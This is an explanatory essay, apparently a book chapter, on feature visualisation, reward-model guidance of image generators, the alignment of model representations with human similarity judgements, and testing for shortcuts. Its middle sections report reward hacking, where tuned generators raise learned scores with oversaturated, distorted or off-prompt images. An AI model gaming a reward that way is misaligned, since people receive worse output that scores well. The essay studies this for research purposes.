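Even when a recognisable feature comes from the network, a single picture can mislead. Olah and colleagues maximised one unit inside a network and got a picture that seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then generated several pictures for the same unit, making them differ from one another as much as possible. Some had no eyes, and the pictures mainly shared the texture of fur. The unit also responded to a real photograph of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

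Finding out whether a picture's human-like look comes from the model or from the constraints requires comparing pictures with one of the two held fixed. Some later experiments hold the model fixed and vary the constraints, and others do the reverse.

### Changing the model

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied adversarial training to a standard ResNet-50, teaching it to ignore small changes to an image. They then maximised its class scores without the blurring or shifting that others had relied on.

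One demonstration used a classifier with nine broad animal classes, such as "cat". The search started from ordinary photographs and altered them over 500 steps to raise the classifier's score for another class. The total change was limited to 300, but images of this size can differ by at most 388, so the search could reach almost any image. The results resembled the target classes. The same procedure produces noise with an ordinary network, so the human-like look here comes mainly from the model rather than the procedure.

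To generate varied pictures from scratch, the search started each one from a blurry random blend with the average colours and layout of its class, and could move it by at most 40. The look of these pictures therefore comes partly from the starting point.

The generated ImageNet pictures scored better than those from BigGAN, then a leading generator, on one measure of quality and worse on another. The Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier classifies the images confidently and they cover many classes, was 259.0 for these pictures, 233.1 for BigGAN and 331.9 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images, was 36.0 for these pictures and 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues give a plausible reason for the high Inception Score. Their images are in effect adversarial examples,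 which often carry over from one classifier to another, so a score based on a classifier will be too high.

The classifier that generated these pictures correctly labelled only 45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Generating a convincing example of a class is evidently quite a different skill from sorting photographs into classes.

Adversarial training didn't remove visible shortcuts either. Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier only on horses and zebras, limiting how much any single pixel value could change. The classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and raising the horse score of a zebra picture did not produce the expected change from zebra to horse. Blue sky, like the grass behind a cow, is large and easy to see, so training against small changes doesn't stop a network from relying on it.

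The 500-step demonstration is the closest of these experiments to the commenter's test and to the image that Soares demanded. The result is better than Soares expected. But the researchers judged the resemblance themselves, and this kind of search stops at a high score that isn't guaranteed to be the highest.

### Building the picture at several resolutions

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a classifier on four copies of each image at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with noise and small shifts added. They combined the predictions from several of its layers. Gradient ascent on this classifier produced changes that people could interpret, which is evidence in the model's favour. In a separate experiment, they left ordinary classifiers unchanged and altered only how the search represented an image. This also produced interpretable pictures,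 but because of the constraint on the search rather than any change to the classifiers.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed the second method with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, so their similarity measures how well a caption fits an image. Adjusting the pixels directly to raise this score produced noise. They then represented the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together. They also added noise and random shifts at each step. After 100 steps, this produced recognisable volcanoes, winter streets and national flags. Using the noise and shifts without the layers produced only some structure.

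The layers work because they change which patterns grow fastest. If making any pixel slightly bluer raises the score at a rate g, a variable that controls one pixel has a gradient of g. A variable that colours the whole frame of 50,176 pixels has a gradient of 50,176g, so the picture turns blue long before any single pixel changes much. For a fine checkerboard, the contributions from half the pixels cancel those from the other half, so the gradient is about zero. Broad shapes therefore appear first and detail fills in afterwards, roughly as in a photograph.

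The finest layer can still represent any picture, including the noise that plain ascent finds, so the constraint excludes no images and only changes which one the search reaches. Fort and Whitaker describe the images that match a caption as a region containing both sensible pictures and noise, and the noise can match almost perfectly. CLIP evidently contains enough information about volcanoes to produce a picture of one, but its score does not reliably rank that picture above noise, although people would do so without hesitation.

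The researchers also had to add some human judgement. Without correction, the search tended to write the requested content in the picture as text, so part of the most volcano-like picture might be the word "volcano". They stopped this by subtracting a share of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", and subtracted another for "multiple exposure" to avoid stacked images. Some CLIP models made very poor generators, and Fort and Whitaker could not find out why.

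### Generators steered by a score

A generator supplies the p(x) that a classifier lacks, and guidance is the method of steering that combines the two as p(x)·P(c | x)^w. Taking logarithms and then the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust a half-finished picture:

∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log P(c | x)

In classifier guidance, a diffusion model removes noise from an image in steps, and each step follows the sum of two gradients. One comes from the diffusion model and pulls the picture towards typical images. The other comes from the classifier and is the same kind of gradient that produces fooling images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaces the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one, since an ordinary classifier's gradient makes mostly meaningless changes. Most of the realism in a guided picture comes from the diffusion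 model, so that realism is weak evidence about the classifier.

Developers of text-to-image models now retrain the generator itself to earn a high score from a reward model, which predicts which images people will like. The reward model learns from people's choices between two images made for the same prompt. It gives each image x a score r(x), and the predicted chance that people prefer image A to image B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If A scores 2 points higher than B, that chance is 88%. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes. Its developers combined it with a separate penalty for tricks they had already seen generators use to raise their scores.

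Such tricks are known as reward hacking, in which the score goes up but people would judge the images worse. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned a small generator on several rewards in turn. Tuning on HPS, a popular preference model, made the colours vivid and then unrealistic, and lowered automatic measures of whether the picture matched the prompt. Tuning on rewards for containing the right objects made scenes plain and lowered the preference scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports the same oversaturation from a version of HPS, and an unnaturally dark style from another reward model. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), 500 steps of tuning on a newer version of HPS produced a high-scoring image that did not follow its prompt.

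Some images had bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head under every reward that Hong and colleagues tried. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as free of such faults. HPS gave the fault-free image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is close to chance, and a model of aesthetic quality did so in 42%. These scores therefore provide little training signal against such faults when they are used to tune a generator.

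Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest numbers on one score rising while others fall, in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They first measured how often each of four models, including CLIP, predicted people's actual choices. They then tuned a generator only on CLIP's score and tracked the other three models' scores.

| Scoring model | Correct predictions of people's choices | Change in score after 400 steps of tuning on CLIP |
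|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −4.38% |

In the first 200 steps, CLIP's score rose by 3.4% and the others hardly changed. The HPS and HP scores fell only later, as extremal Goodhart would predict. But by the end, the scores from ICT and HP, the two best predictors of human choices, conflicted. At least one of them must have become a poor predictor of people's judgements of the tuned images, but it is impossible to tell which from the table.

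A general weakness of this evidence is that Hong's and Ba's teams measured falls in other automatic scores, and a model that predicts human ratings well on ordinary images may not do so on the unfamiliar images that tuning produces. There is also some evidence that tuning helps. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, tuning on HPS raised the generator's overall result on a separate benchmark from 0.278 to 0.359, despite the odd limbs. *Z-Reward* (2026) reports that people comparing images without knowing which model had made them preferred the tuned model as its reward rose. A higher score from a learned reward therefore often means better pictures, at least for a while and with a good reward model. The oversaturated images leave little doubt that tuning can also make pictures worse, but it is much less certain how soon people's ratings start to fall.

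The choice of reward model matters even when the preference data is the same. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compares two reward models trained on the same data but built on different kinds of network. Generators tuned on them developed different strengths, one in visual structure and the other in following the text. This is another example of underspecification, like the 50 networks that shared a test score. Two reward models can agree about ordinary pictures and still lead a generator to produce different images when it is tuned to maximise their scores.

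### How much of a high score is real

A simple model shows when choosing by an imperfect score works. Suppose each candidate image has a true quality Q and a score S = Q + E, where E is an error independent of Q. Q and E each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone generates 1,000 candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The standard deviation of S is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values is 3.24 on average, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Quality and error contribute to the score in the same way, so on average half of the winning score, about 2.3, is true quality and the other half is error. Choosing by quality alone would have given an average of 3.24. The winning score is therefore higher than the image's true quality on average, but selecting by score still helps a lot, and searching more candidates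 helps further.

That last conclusion depends on extreme errors being very rare. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above t is 1/t² for any t above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is then typically about 38 and the next largest about 24, so differences in quality, usually a point or two, have almost no influence on which candidate scores highest.

| | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
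|---|---|---|
| Normal error: winning score | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Normal error: true quality | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed error: typical winning score | 38 | 1,200 |
| Heavy-tailed error: true quality | 0.08 | 0.003 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, searching a thousand times more raises the score about thirtyfold and brings the real gain even closer to zero.

Fooling images resemble the second case, since the classifier's errors are large enough to outweigh everything a person would care about. A short run of tuning with a good reward model is more like the first. The simple model assumes that errors are equally likely for every image, but a network's errors are probably larger on images unlike its training examples, and a strong search tends to find such images. Gradient ascent is a far stronger search than picking the best of 1,000, because it reaches images that random sampling would almost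 never produce.

### Penalising unusual images

If the large errors lie among strange images, it makes sense to discourage strangeness. Hong and colleagues note that some tuning methods do this with a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Write p(x) for how likely the original generator is to produce an image and q(x) for the tuned one. Training then maximises the average, over the tuned generator's images, of

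r(x) − β ln(q(x)/p(x)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q(x) is proportional to p(x)·e^(r(x)/β). If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, this is exactly the guidance formula, with w equal to 1/β.

According to the formula, an image that was originally a million times less likely than an ordinary one will appear equally often under the penalty only if its reward is higher by β times the natural logarithm of a million, or about 13.8β. Static is so much rarer than that in a good generator's output that no plausible score would make it reappear. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) treats drift away from realistic images as a root cause of reward hacking, which is consistent with this.

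Ba and colleagues argue instead that methods go wrong by aiming at one target score for every prompt, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. An accurate picture of a grey concrete wall can't score as high as one of a sunset. But the target in the loss they criticise is a constant, and a constant doesn't affect the direction of training. The harm more likely arises because nothing stops the tuning once the picture is as good as a picture of a wall can be. Their remedy addresses this by generating a batch of images for each prompt, keeping those that no other image beats on all scores at once, and tuning the rest towards them. People preferred the method's images in close to 80% of comparisons. The method also works as a kind of penalty, because its targets are images that the generator can already make.

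A penalty on the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) can fail if errors are heavy-tailed and scores have no upper limit. With the 1/t² errors described earlier, one image in a trillion has an error above a million. If the tuned generator produces such images one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, the average score rises by at least 1,000, but the penalised average is only about 0.02. The other 999 images in 1,000 are no better than they were. Capping the score would prevent this.

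The penalty makes good images harder to produce if they are unusual. Suppose someone asks for a clock showing twenty to four, and the original generator produces 999 clocks showing ten past ten for every correct one. For the correct clock to appear as often as the wrong one, its reward has to be 6.9β higher, and a reward model that is insensitive to the position of the hands won't produce that difference. The penalty depends only on how rare an image was under the original generator, not on whether it is correct or absurd. Lowering β would make it easier for the correct clock to appear, but also for oversaturated images whose scores are too high.

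## Whether models group things as people do

Besides checking a classifier's or reward model's answers about single images, researchers can test whether models and people judge the same things to be alike. Most people would say a cow is more like a horse than a truck. A classifier can label all three correctly even if its representation doesn't reflect this, because the standard loss for a picture of a cow is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "horse" or to "truck".

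Representational similarity is the degree to which a model represents as similar the things that people judge to be similar. Measuring it requires no labels, so it can be measured even in models that have no categories. It can also suggest what criteria a model uses to categorize. For example, if a model represents a cow in a field as more similar to an empty field than to a horse in a stable, its criterion for "cow" may well include grass.

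### Three pictures at a time

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The remaining two are the pair that this person finds most alike. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, point out that, unlike similarity ratings, this task doesn't require people to use a rating scale in the same way as one another or to know how similar two things seem to them.

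Most of the evidence comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The similarity task uses one photograph of each kind and shows them three at a time. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) reports 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people. These answers cover fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets.

The task has no correct answers. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone would pick the candelabra as the odd one out, but people could disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Random guessing matches a person's answer a third of the time. If 60 people in 100 pick the knife, no prediction can match more than 60% of the answers. The dataset's creators collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 random triplets and estimated that the average limit is 67.2%. Other estimates are 66.7% and 67.8%. A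 model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between random guessing and the limit.

To get a model's answer, researchers compute its representation of each image and compare them in pairs, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in a and b, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. Two representations that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The model's odd one out is the image outside the most similar pair.

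*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) shows a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture. Suppose, to simplify, that a representation has only two numbers, one higher for mammals and the other higher for a certain colour and texture. Let the fox be (1, 2), the starfish (0, 2) and the cat (2, 0). The table gives the similarities between the animals, first with these numbers and then with each animal's mammal number tripled.

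| Pair | Original numbers | Mammal number tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Fox and cat | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Starfish and cat | 0 | 0 |
| Odd one out | Cat | Starfish |

The model represented the fox and the cat as mammals from the start, but gave this information too little weight. Any multiplier above 2 would have changed the answer. Researchers can also turn the three similarities into probabilities with the formula classifiers use for class scores. With the original numbers, the model picks the cat with probability 0.49, the starfish with 0.31 and the fox with 0.20.

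### What agreement depends on

Muttenthaler, Dippel and their colleagues gave this test to a wide range of vision models. Better classifiers were hardly more likely to agree with people. Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out agreement was 0.099. Among models trained on ImageNet, the number of parameters made no difference to agreement.

The training objective mattered much more. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different losses differed substantially in their agreement with people. Different architectures trained with the same loss agreed with people about equally often, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied a lot. The results were similar on two other datasets, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. This makes sense if the usual loss does little to make a network place cows near horses, since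 its accuracy could then improve a lot without the two moving closer.

To find the best way to reweight each representation, the researchers also fitted a matrix that could rescale and mix its numbers, much as tripling the mammal number did. They tested the result on images they had left out of the fitting. The models with the most varied training data did best, scoring between 60% and 61.5%. All of these were trained on captioned images except one, which was trained on a very large private Google collection. The captioned-image models scored about the same even though their datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data of this kind would close the remaining gap.

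Later work seems more favourable to size. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) say in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* that large architectures and diverse training data typically bring models closer to people. Both claims can be true, because the 2022 comparison of sizes looked at ImageNet models, whereas the largest models usually also have the most varied data.

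The networks also matched people's similarity judgments better for food and animals than for sports equipment or royal objects. On triplets where people should be nearly unanimous, ImageNet models still made many errors, while models trained on more varied data made almost none. The remaining mismatch between those models and people must therefore be mostly on triplets where people disagree among themselves, which is much less worrying.

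A score for how well a model agrees with people doesn't show which properties of the images both rely on. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) addresses that question, as does *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025), which used 360 photographs of rocks. Sanders and colleagues had vision-language models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. They used the ratings to build an eight-dimensional space in which similar rocks lie close together, then rotated and stretched it to fit dimensions derived from human data.

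GPT-4o's correlation with people was about 0.93 on how light a rock is and 0.91 on how shiny it is, but only 0.32 on how red or green it is. On redness and greenness, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.009, while one of Alibaba's Qwen models reached 0.75. When the researchers used ten dimensions instead of eight for GPT-4o's space, its correlation for red and green rose to 0.80. GPT-4o's ratings therefore did contain information about hue, but hue affected them less than it affected people's. Sanders and colleagues argue that comparing overall similarities can therefore understate how well a model matches people, because both may use the same properties but weight them differently.

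### Training models on human similarities

If models have the right information but weight it wrongly, training them on human similarity judgments should help. However, THINGS has too few images for direct training. According to Lampinen and Greff, a powerful vision model trained directly on them soon overfits and loses many of its earlier skills. AligNet, a method that appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, avoids this by using an intermediate model. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in full.

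They began with SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match images with captions. They kept its weights fixed and fitted only a linear transformation of its representation to the THINGS judgments. The training targets were estimated probabilities of each answer, so that the model would learn people's uncertainty as well as their most common choice. This raised its agreement on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. The adjusted model could then be used as a "teacher" to supply human-like answers for new images.

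Next, they used the teacher to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into clusters. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet rather than collecting human judgments.

Finally, they trained other vision models, the "students", to give the same probabilities. If the teacher gives possible answer k a probability of t_k and the student gives it s_k, the loss for a triplet is, apart from a scaling factor,

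Σ t_k ln(t_k / s_k).

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the teacher gives the starfish 0.85, the cat 0.10 and the fox 0.05. A student with the original numbers from the fox example has a loss of 0.62, and training would raise the weight it gives to being a mammal. Training also included a penalty for moving the student's weights far from their starting values.

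On THINGS, the students scored between 34.8% and 51.2% before this training and between 59.4% and 62.5% after it. The researchers also collected a new dataset, Levels, from 473 people. Each triplet has three images from different categories, three from the same category, or two from one category and one from another. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the majority human answer before and after training.

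| Student and its original training | Three categories | One category | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (ImageNet labels) | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa (writing captions) | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| SigLIP (matching captions) | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv1 (images only) | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 (images only) | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
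| Agreement among people | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

The first row shows that before AligNet, ViT-L agreed with people 93.7% of the time when two of the three images shared a category, but did little better than guessing when all three came from different categories. It had learned from its training to tell a thousand classes apart, but almost nothing about which of them people find alike.

After training, several scores are higher than the agreement among people. The figure for people compares one person's answer with the majority of the others who judged the same triplet. Any one person has some unusual opinions, so a model that always gives the typical answer can match the majority more often than a typical person does. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the models are better than people at judging what people find similar.

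The researchers also trained students on the answers of a SigLIP teacher that they had not fitted to THINGS, which helps show how much of the improvement came from human judgments. With that teacher, ViT-L rose from 35.5% to 57.8% on triplets from three categories, about two thirds of its full gain, so much of its improvement came from copying a model with richer training. The human judgments added about 11 points. DINOv2 fell from 57.4% to 49.4% with the unfitted teacher and rose to 68.6% with the fitted one, so its gain depended on the human judgments.

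The student models' uncertainty also became more like people's. People take longer over triplets they find difficult. On triplets from three categories, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 before training to between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards.

### Gains and losses on other tasks

Higher agreement would matter more if it changed more than the answers to odd-one-out questions, so Muttenthaler, Greff and their colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could learn new categories from the students' representations with one labelled image per category. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases over ten datasets. DINOv2's accuracy on a dataset of pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier value.

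Accuracy also rose when the test images came from different subtypes than the training images, such as when a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and has to recognise others. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong and people get right more often, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

In one student model, pictures of lizards originally lay close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After training, the lizard pictures lay close to other animals. The researchers say this could help when someone gives the model a single lizard as an example of "animal", because the model is then more likely to return other animals and less likely to return fruit.

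The Max Planck Society's press release *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) says that the trained models show no loss in performance, which is too strong for the one-shot test, where 8 of the 40 cases did not improve. Simpler ways of raising agreement on one test can clearly lower it on others. When the researchers only fitted a linear transformation to the small ViT-S model, without the rest of the AligNet procedure, its agreement on THINGS rose from 39.3% to 50.0%. But its agreement on Levels triplets fell from 51.3% to 43.4% when the images came from a single category, and from 92.2% to 85.3% when they came from two.

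This kind of loss isn't surprising, because THINGS has only one photograph of each kind of object. Its judgments may show that dogs are more like cats than like chairs, but not how two pictures of the same kind of dog differ. A transformation fitted to them can discard such differences without penalty. The AligNet researchers included terms in both stages of training to preserve these differences. Even so, full AligNet training made no apparent difference to agreement about pictures of fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect that this is because THINGS contains fewer such objects than animals and cars.

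Muttenthaler and colleagues also doubt that perfect agreement is always desirable, since human judgments contain flaws and contradictions. A model that tells apart two kinds of skin lesion, for example, might do better if it keeps some distinctions most people wouldn't notice.

### When fitting picks the wrong model

Fitting can make a model agree with people even if it started out with different weights. Changing one number was enough to change the answer from the cat to the starfish. For a representation of 768 numbers, a full matrix has 589,824 entries to adjust. If two models both predict human answers well after so much adjustment, it's doubtful whether the better one started out closer to people.

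Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this in simulations where they knew which model had produced the answers. They fitted each of 20 vision models to the THINGS judgments and made its answers as variable as people's. They then replaced the human participants with one of the fitted models, drawing simulated odd-one-out answers from its probabilities. They fitted all 20 original models to these answers from scratch and checked which one best predicted answers on new images. If the method works, it should be the model that produced the answers.

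With a few thousand triplets to fit, the right model ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for picking at random. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 triplets and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million, as the improvement from more data levelled off.

One version of CLIP was often mistaken for the model that had produced the answers, and the models that the fitting had changed most were harder to identify. Giving every model the same number of entries to adjust did not help. For a larger set of models, the researchers checked only whether the selected model had the right type of training (with labels, without labels, or with captions), which it did in 73.7% of cases.

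Less flexible fitting makes the right model easier to identify but predicts human answers less well. Identification is harder in a real experiment than in these simulations because none of the candidate models is the human visual system. Finding the model that best predicts people's answers then shows only which candidate can be adjusted to match them most successfully.

This result weakens the claim that models with varied training data agree best with people, because that claim rests largely on scores after fitting. The claim that size and architecture matter little is safer, because it also held without fitting. AligNet's scores don't depend on fitting a new matrix for each test, but its training has a related effect. It made the students' representations much more alike, so we can learn little from their agreement with people about any remaining differences between them.

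A fit between two models' representations is also weak evidence that they contain the same concepts. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found that a method could convert one model's representation into another's even though the individual concepts in the two did not reliably match.

### Alike in what respect?

Whether two things seem alike can depend on what else is in view. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. But when people were shown a picture of a deer as context, they grouped the dog with the horse and left out the canoe.

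In their model, the context image sets the weights used to compare the other three, as if a picture of a deer raised the weight of the mammal number in the fox example. This improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version that ignored context. Models already trained with AligNet also improved, so a single fixed set of similarities had missed some effects of context.

The way the researchers built their triplets may exaggerate the effect. The original participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like the central one. Born and her colleagues combined those two with a picture the person hadn't chosen, which they treated as the odd one out. A dog and a horse-drawn cart can each resemble a deer without being much like each other, so some of the influence of context was built into the triplets. Still, it's hard to see how any fixed set of distances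 could capture every comparison people make, since the dog and the cart are alike in one way and different in another.

Demircan and colleagues suggest that the similarities people see between things come from having to learn new groupings quickly. For example, a painter may group an apple by its colour, while a hungry person may group it with other fruit. They trained a network on thousands of small tasks, such as picking out fabric items or small animals, and it had to infer each task from a short series of examples. They then tested only the image representations, as reweighted by this training. These predicted human answers on THINGS better than the original representations did for all four models they tried, and the same was true on Levels, with one unclear result. A network that learned the same tasks without having to infer them from examples usually did worse.

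This training used no human similarity judgments, but human concepts could still influence it because the researchers derived the tasks from features inside a version of CLIP, which learns from captions that people wrote. The experiment therefore supports the idea that learning to regroup things makes a representation more humanlike, but it doesn't show that this works when nobody has supplied the concepts.

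### A shortcut with perfect agreement

Suppose a model recognises cows by grass and camels by sand, and has learned well which kinds of things people consider similar. It represents any large animal on grass as (4, 1), any large animal on sand as (4, 2) and a canoe as (0, 5). For ordinary photographs of a cow, a camel and a canoe, the cow and the camel have the most similar representations, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the canoe is the odd one out, as it would be for people.

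If the cow is standing on a beach instead, the model gives it the same representation as the camel, so their similarity rises to 1 and the odd one out is still the canoe. The model has confused a cow with a camel, but its answer matches people's as well as it did before.

THINGS would probably not reveal this. If its only photograph of a cow showed the animal on grass and its other photographs were equally typical, the model could agree with most people on all 1.7 million triplets that include the cow. Adding a few photographs of cows on beaches would change little, because most triplets compare things as different as a cow, a canoe and a candelabra.

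High similarity therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, although it makes some crude ones less likely. A model that represented pictures only by their backgrounds would probably do badly on THINGS, and AligNet's results on unusual photographs suggest that better agreement often comes with more reliable criteria. In another AligNet test, participants judged triplets on which an aligned model and an unaligned one disagreed, and every participant agreed more often with the aligned model. But the teacher answered the 10 million training triplets without human help, so if it used a shortcut for cows, its students could learn it too.

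A more revealing triplet would have a cow on grass, a cow on sand and a camel on sand. People would pick the camel as the odd one out. The model with the shortcut would pick the cow on grass, because it represents the two animals on sand identically. But someone would have to suspect that the model was using the background before choosing that triplet.

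## Testing behaviour before deployment

A tester who suspects no particular shortcut can still show a model many images and count its mistakes. If the model fails on a share p of images, it classifies all n independently chosen images correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is about 5% when p is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is lower when p is higher. So a tester who sees no failures in n images can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

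If a model gives ten thousand correct answers in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model is for. Lowering this limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many images, and someone has to supply the right answer for each. A single failure in the same test would raise the limit to about 0.047%.

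Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a cow on a beach. A random test set of 10,000 images will contain no such image about 37% of the time (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37). If it contains exactly one and the model labels it correctly, the tester still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model mislabels 90% of such images. Collecting 30 of them by random sampling would take about 300,000 images.

### When deployment differs from the test

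The 3/n limit holds only if the test images are independent and come in the same mix that the model will process in use. If 10,000 frames come from 20 videos of 20 cows, finding no errors in them proves little more than finding none in 20 independent images.

The overall failure rate depends on the mix of images because it is a weighted average. If a share w_g of images belongs to group g, and the model fails on a share e_g of that group, the overall failure rate is the sum of w_g·e_g over all groups. Suppose a model fails on every image of a cow on a beach and on nothing else. If such images make up one in 10,000 of the test set, its failure rate there is 0.01%. That result is correct for the test set, but the same model fails 20% of the time on a coastal farm where one image in five shows a cow on a beach.

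Testers can look for such failures before deployment in several ways, each of which requires knowledge or resources that a plain accuracy test doesn't.

### Accuracy by group

The simplest test is to measure accuracy separately for each group of images. Researchers often do this with Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so bird and background together define four groups, two common and two rare. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, report that a classifier with ordinary training got 84.7% of the test images right on average, but only 51.1% in its worst group.

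This requires somebody to have thought of the background and recorded it for every test image. Delzer and Bender point out that such group labels are rarely available. The rare groups may also be too small to measure accurately. If a group has 40 images and the model gets 36 right, its true accuracy on that group could plausibly be from about 76% to 97%.

Small groups also make it harder to repair a shortcut, because developers have to compare several versions of the repaired model and pick one. Delzer and Bender re-tested a range of repair methods under conditions meant to resemble medical diagnosis, with little data and a very strong link between the shortcut and the label. They had so few images from the rare groups for validation that they could not reliably choose between versions. In the papers that introduced such methods, plenty of rare-group images were often available for this step,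 so the reported results probably overstate how well the methods would work in a hospital.

A good worst-group score on one benchmark is also weak evidence that a model avoids other shortcuts. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares how repair methods rank on different benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, were only mildly correlated. Results on Waterbirds and a third benchmark, NICO++, were negatively correlated, so methods that did better on one tended to do worse on the other.

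### Searching for groups automatically

If nobody has labelled the groups, a program can search for them among the model's errors. The program described in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) fits a simple classifier for each class, using the images' representations to separate those the model got right from those it got wrong. Sorting the images by this classifier's score puts those most like the model's typical failures together, so a person can work out what they have in common.

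The researchers tested the program on a model that sorts CelebA faces into "old" and "young". Women made up 39.5% of the old faces but 55.0% of the old faces the model got wrong. Men made up 31.6% of the young faces but 57.1% of the young faces it got wrong. These figures imply that the model misjudged old women about 1.9 times as often as old men, and young men about 2.9 times as often as young women. The program's scores picked out the rarer gender in each age group more strongly than the model's own confidence did.

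Such a search can only find groups that already produce errors in the labelled images. If the set has no images of cows on beaches, the search can't reveal whether the model fails on them. Delzer and Bender used another automatic tool, which groups images by the regions that influenced the model's answers, and found that it performed poorly when the shortcut was complex or the rare groups were very small, which is when testers most need help.

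### Changing one thing at a time

Testers who can't find enough rare images can make some by editing common ones. For example, they can replace the grass behind a cow with sand and check whether the model's label changes. Because the animal is the same in both versions, even a small test is informative. If the label changes from cow to camel in 60 of 200 pictures, the background must be affecting it, even if the pictures differ from one another in many other ways.

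The edit has to change only what the tester intends, though. Cutting out an animal leaves an edge that a model may react to. The tester also has to think of the factor to vary, as happened with the five-legged dogs. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten factors with two settings each give 1,024 versions of every picture.

Researchers can also change one factor in the training images and see how the trained model's behaviour differs. A study of pneumonia detection used this method to confirm a shortcut that had first shown up in tests at other hospitals.

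### X-rays from three hospital systems

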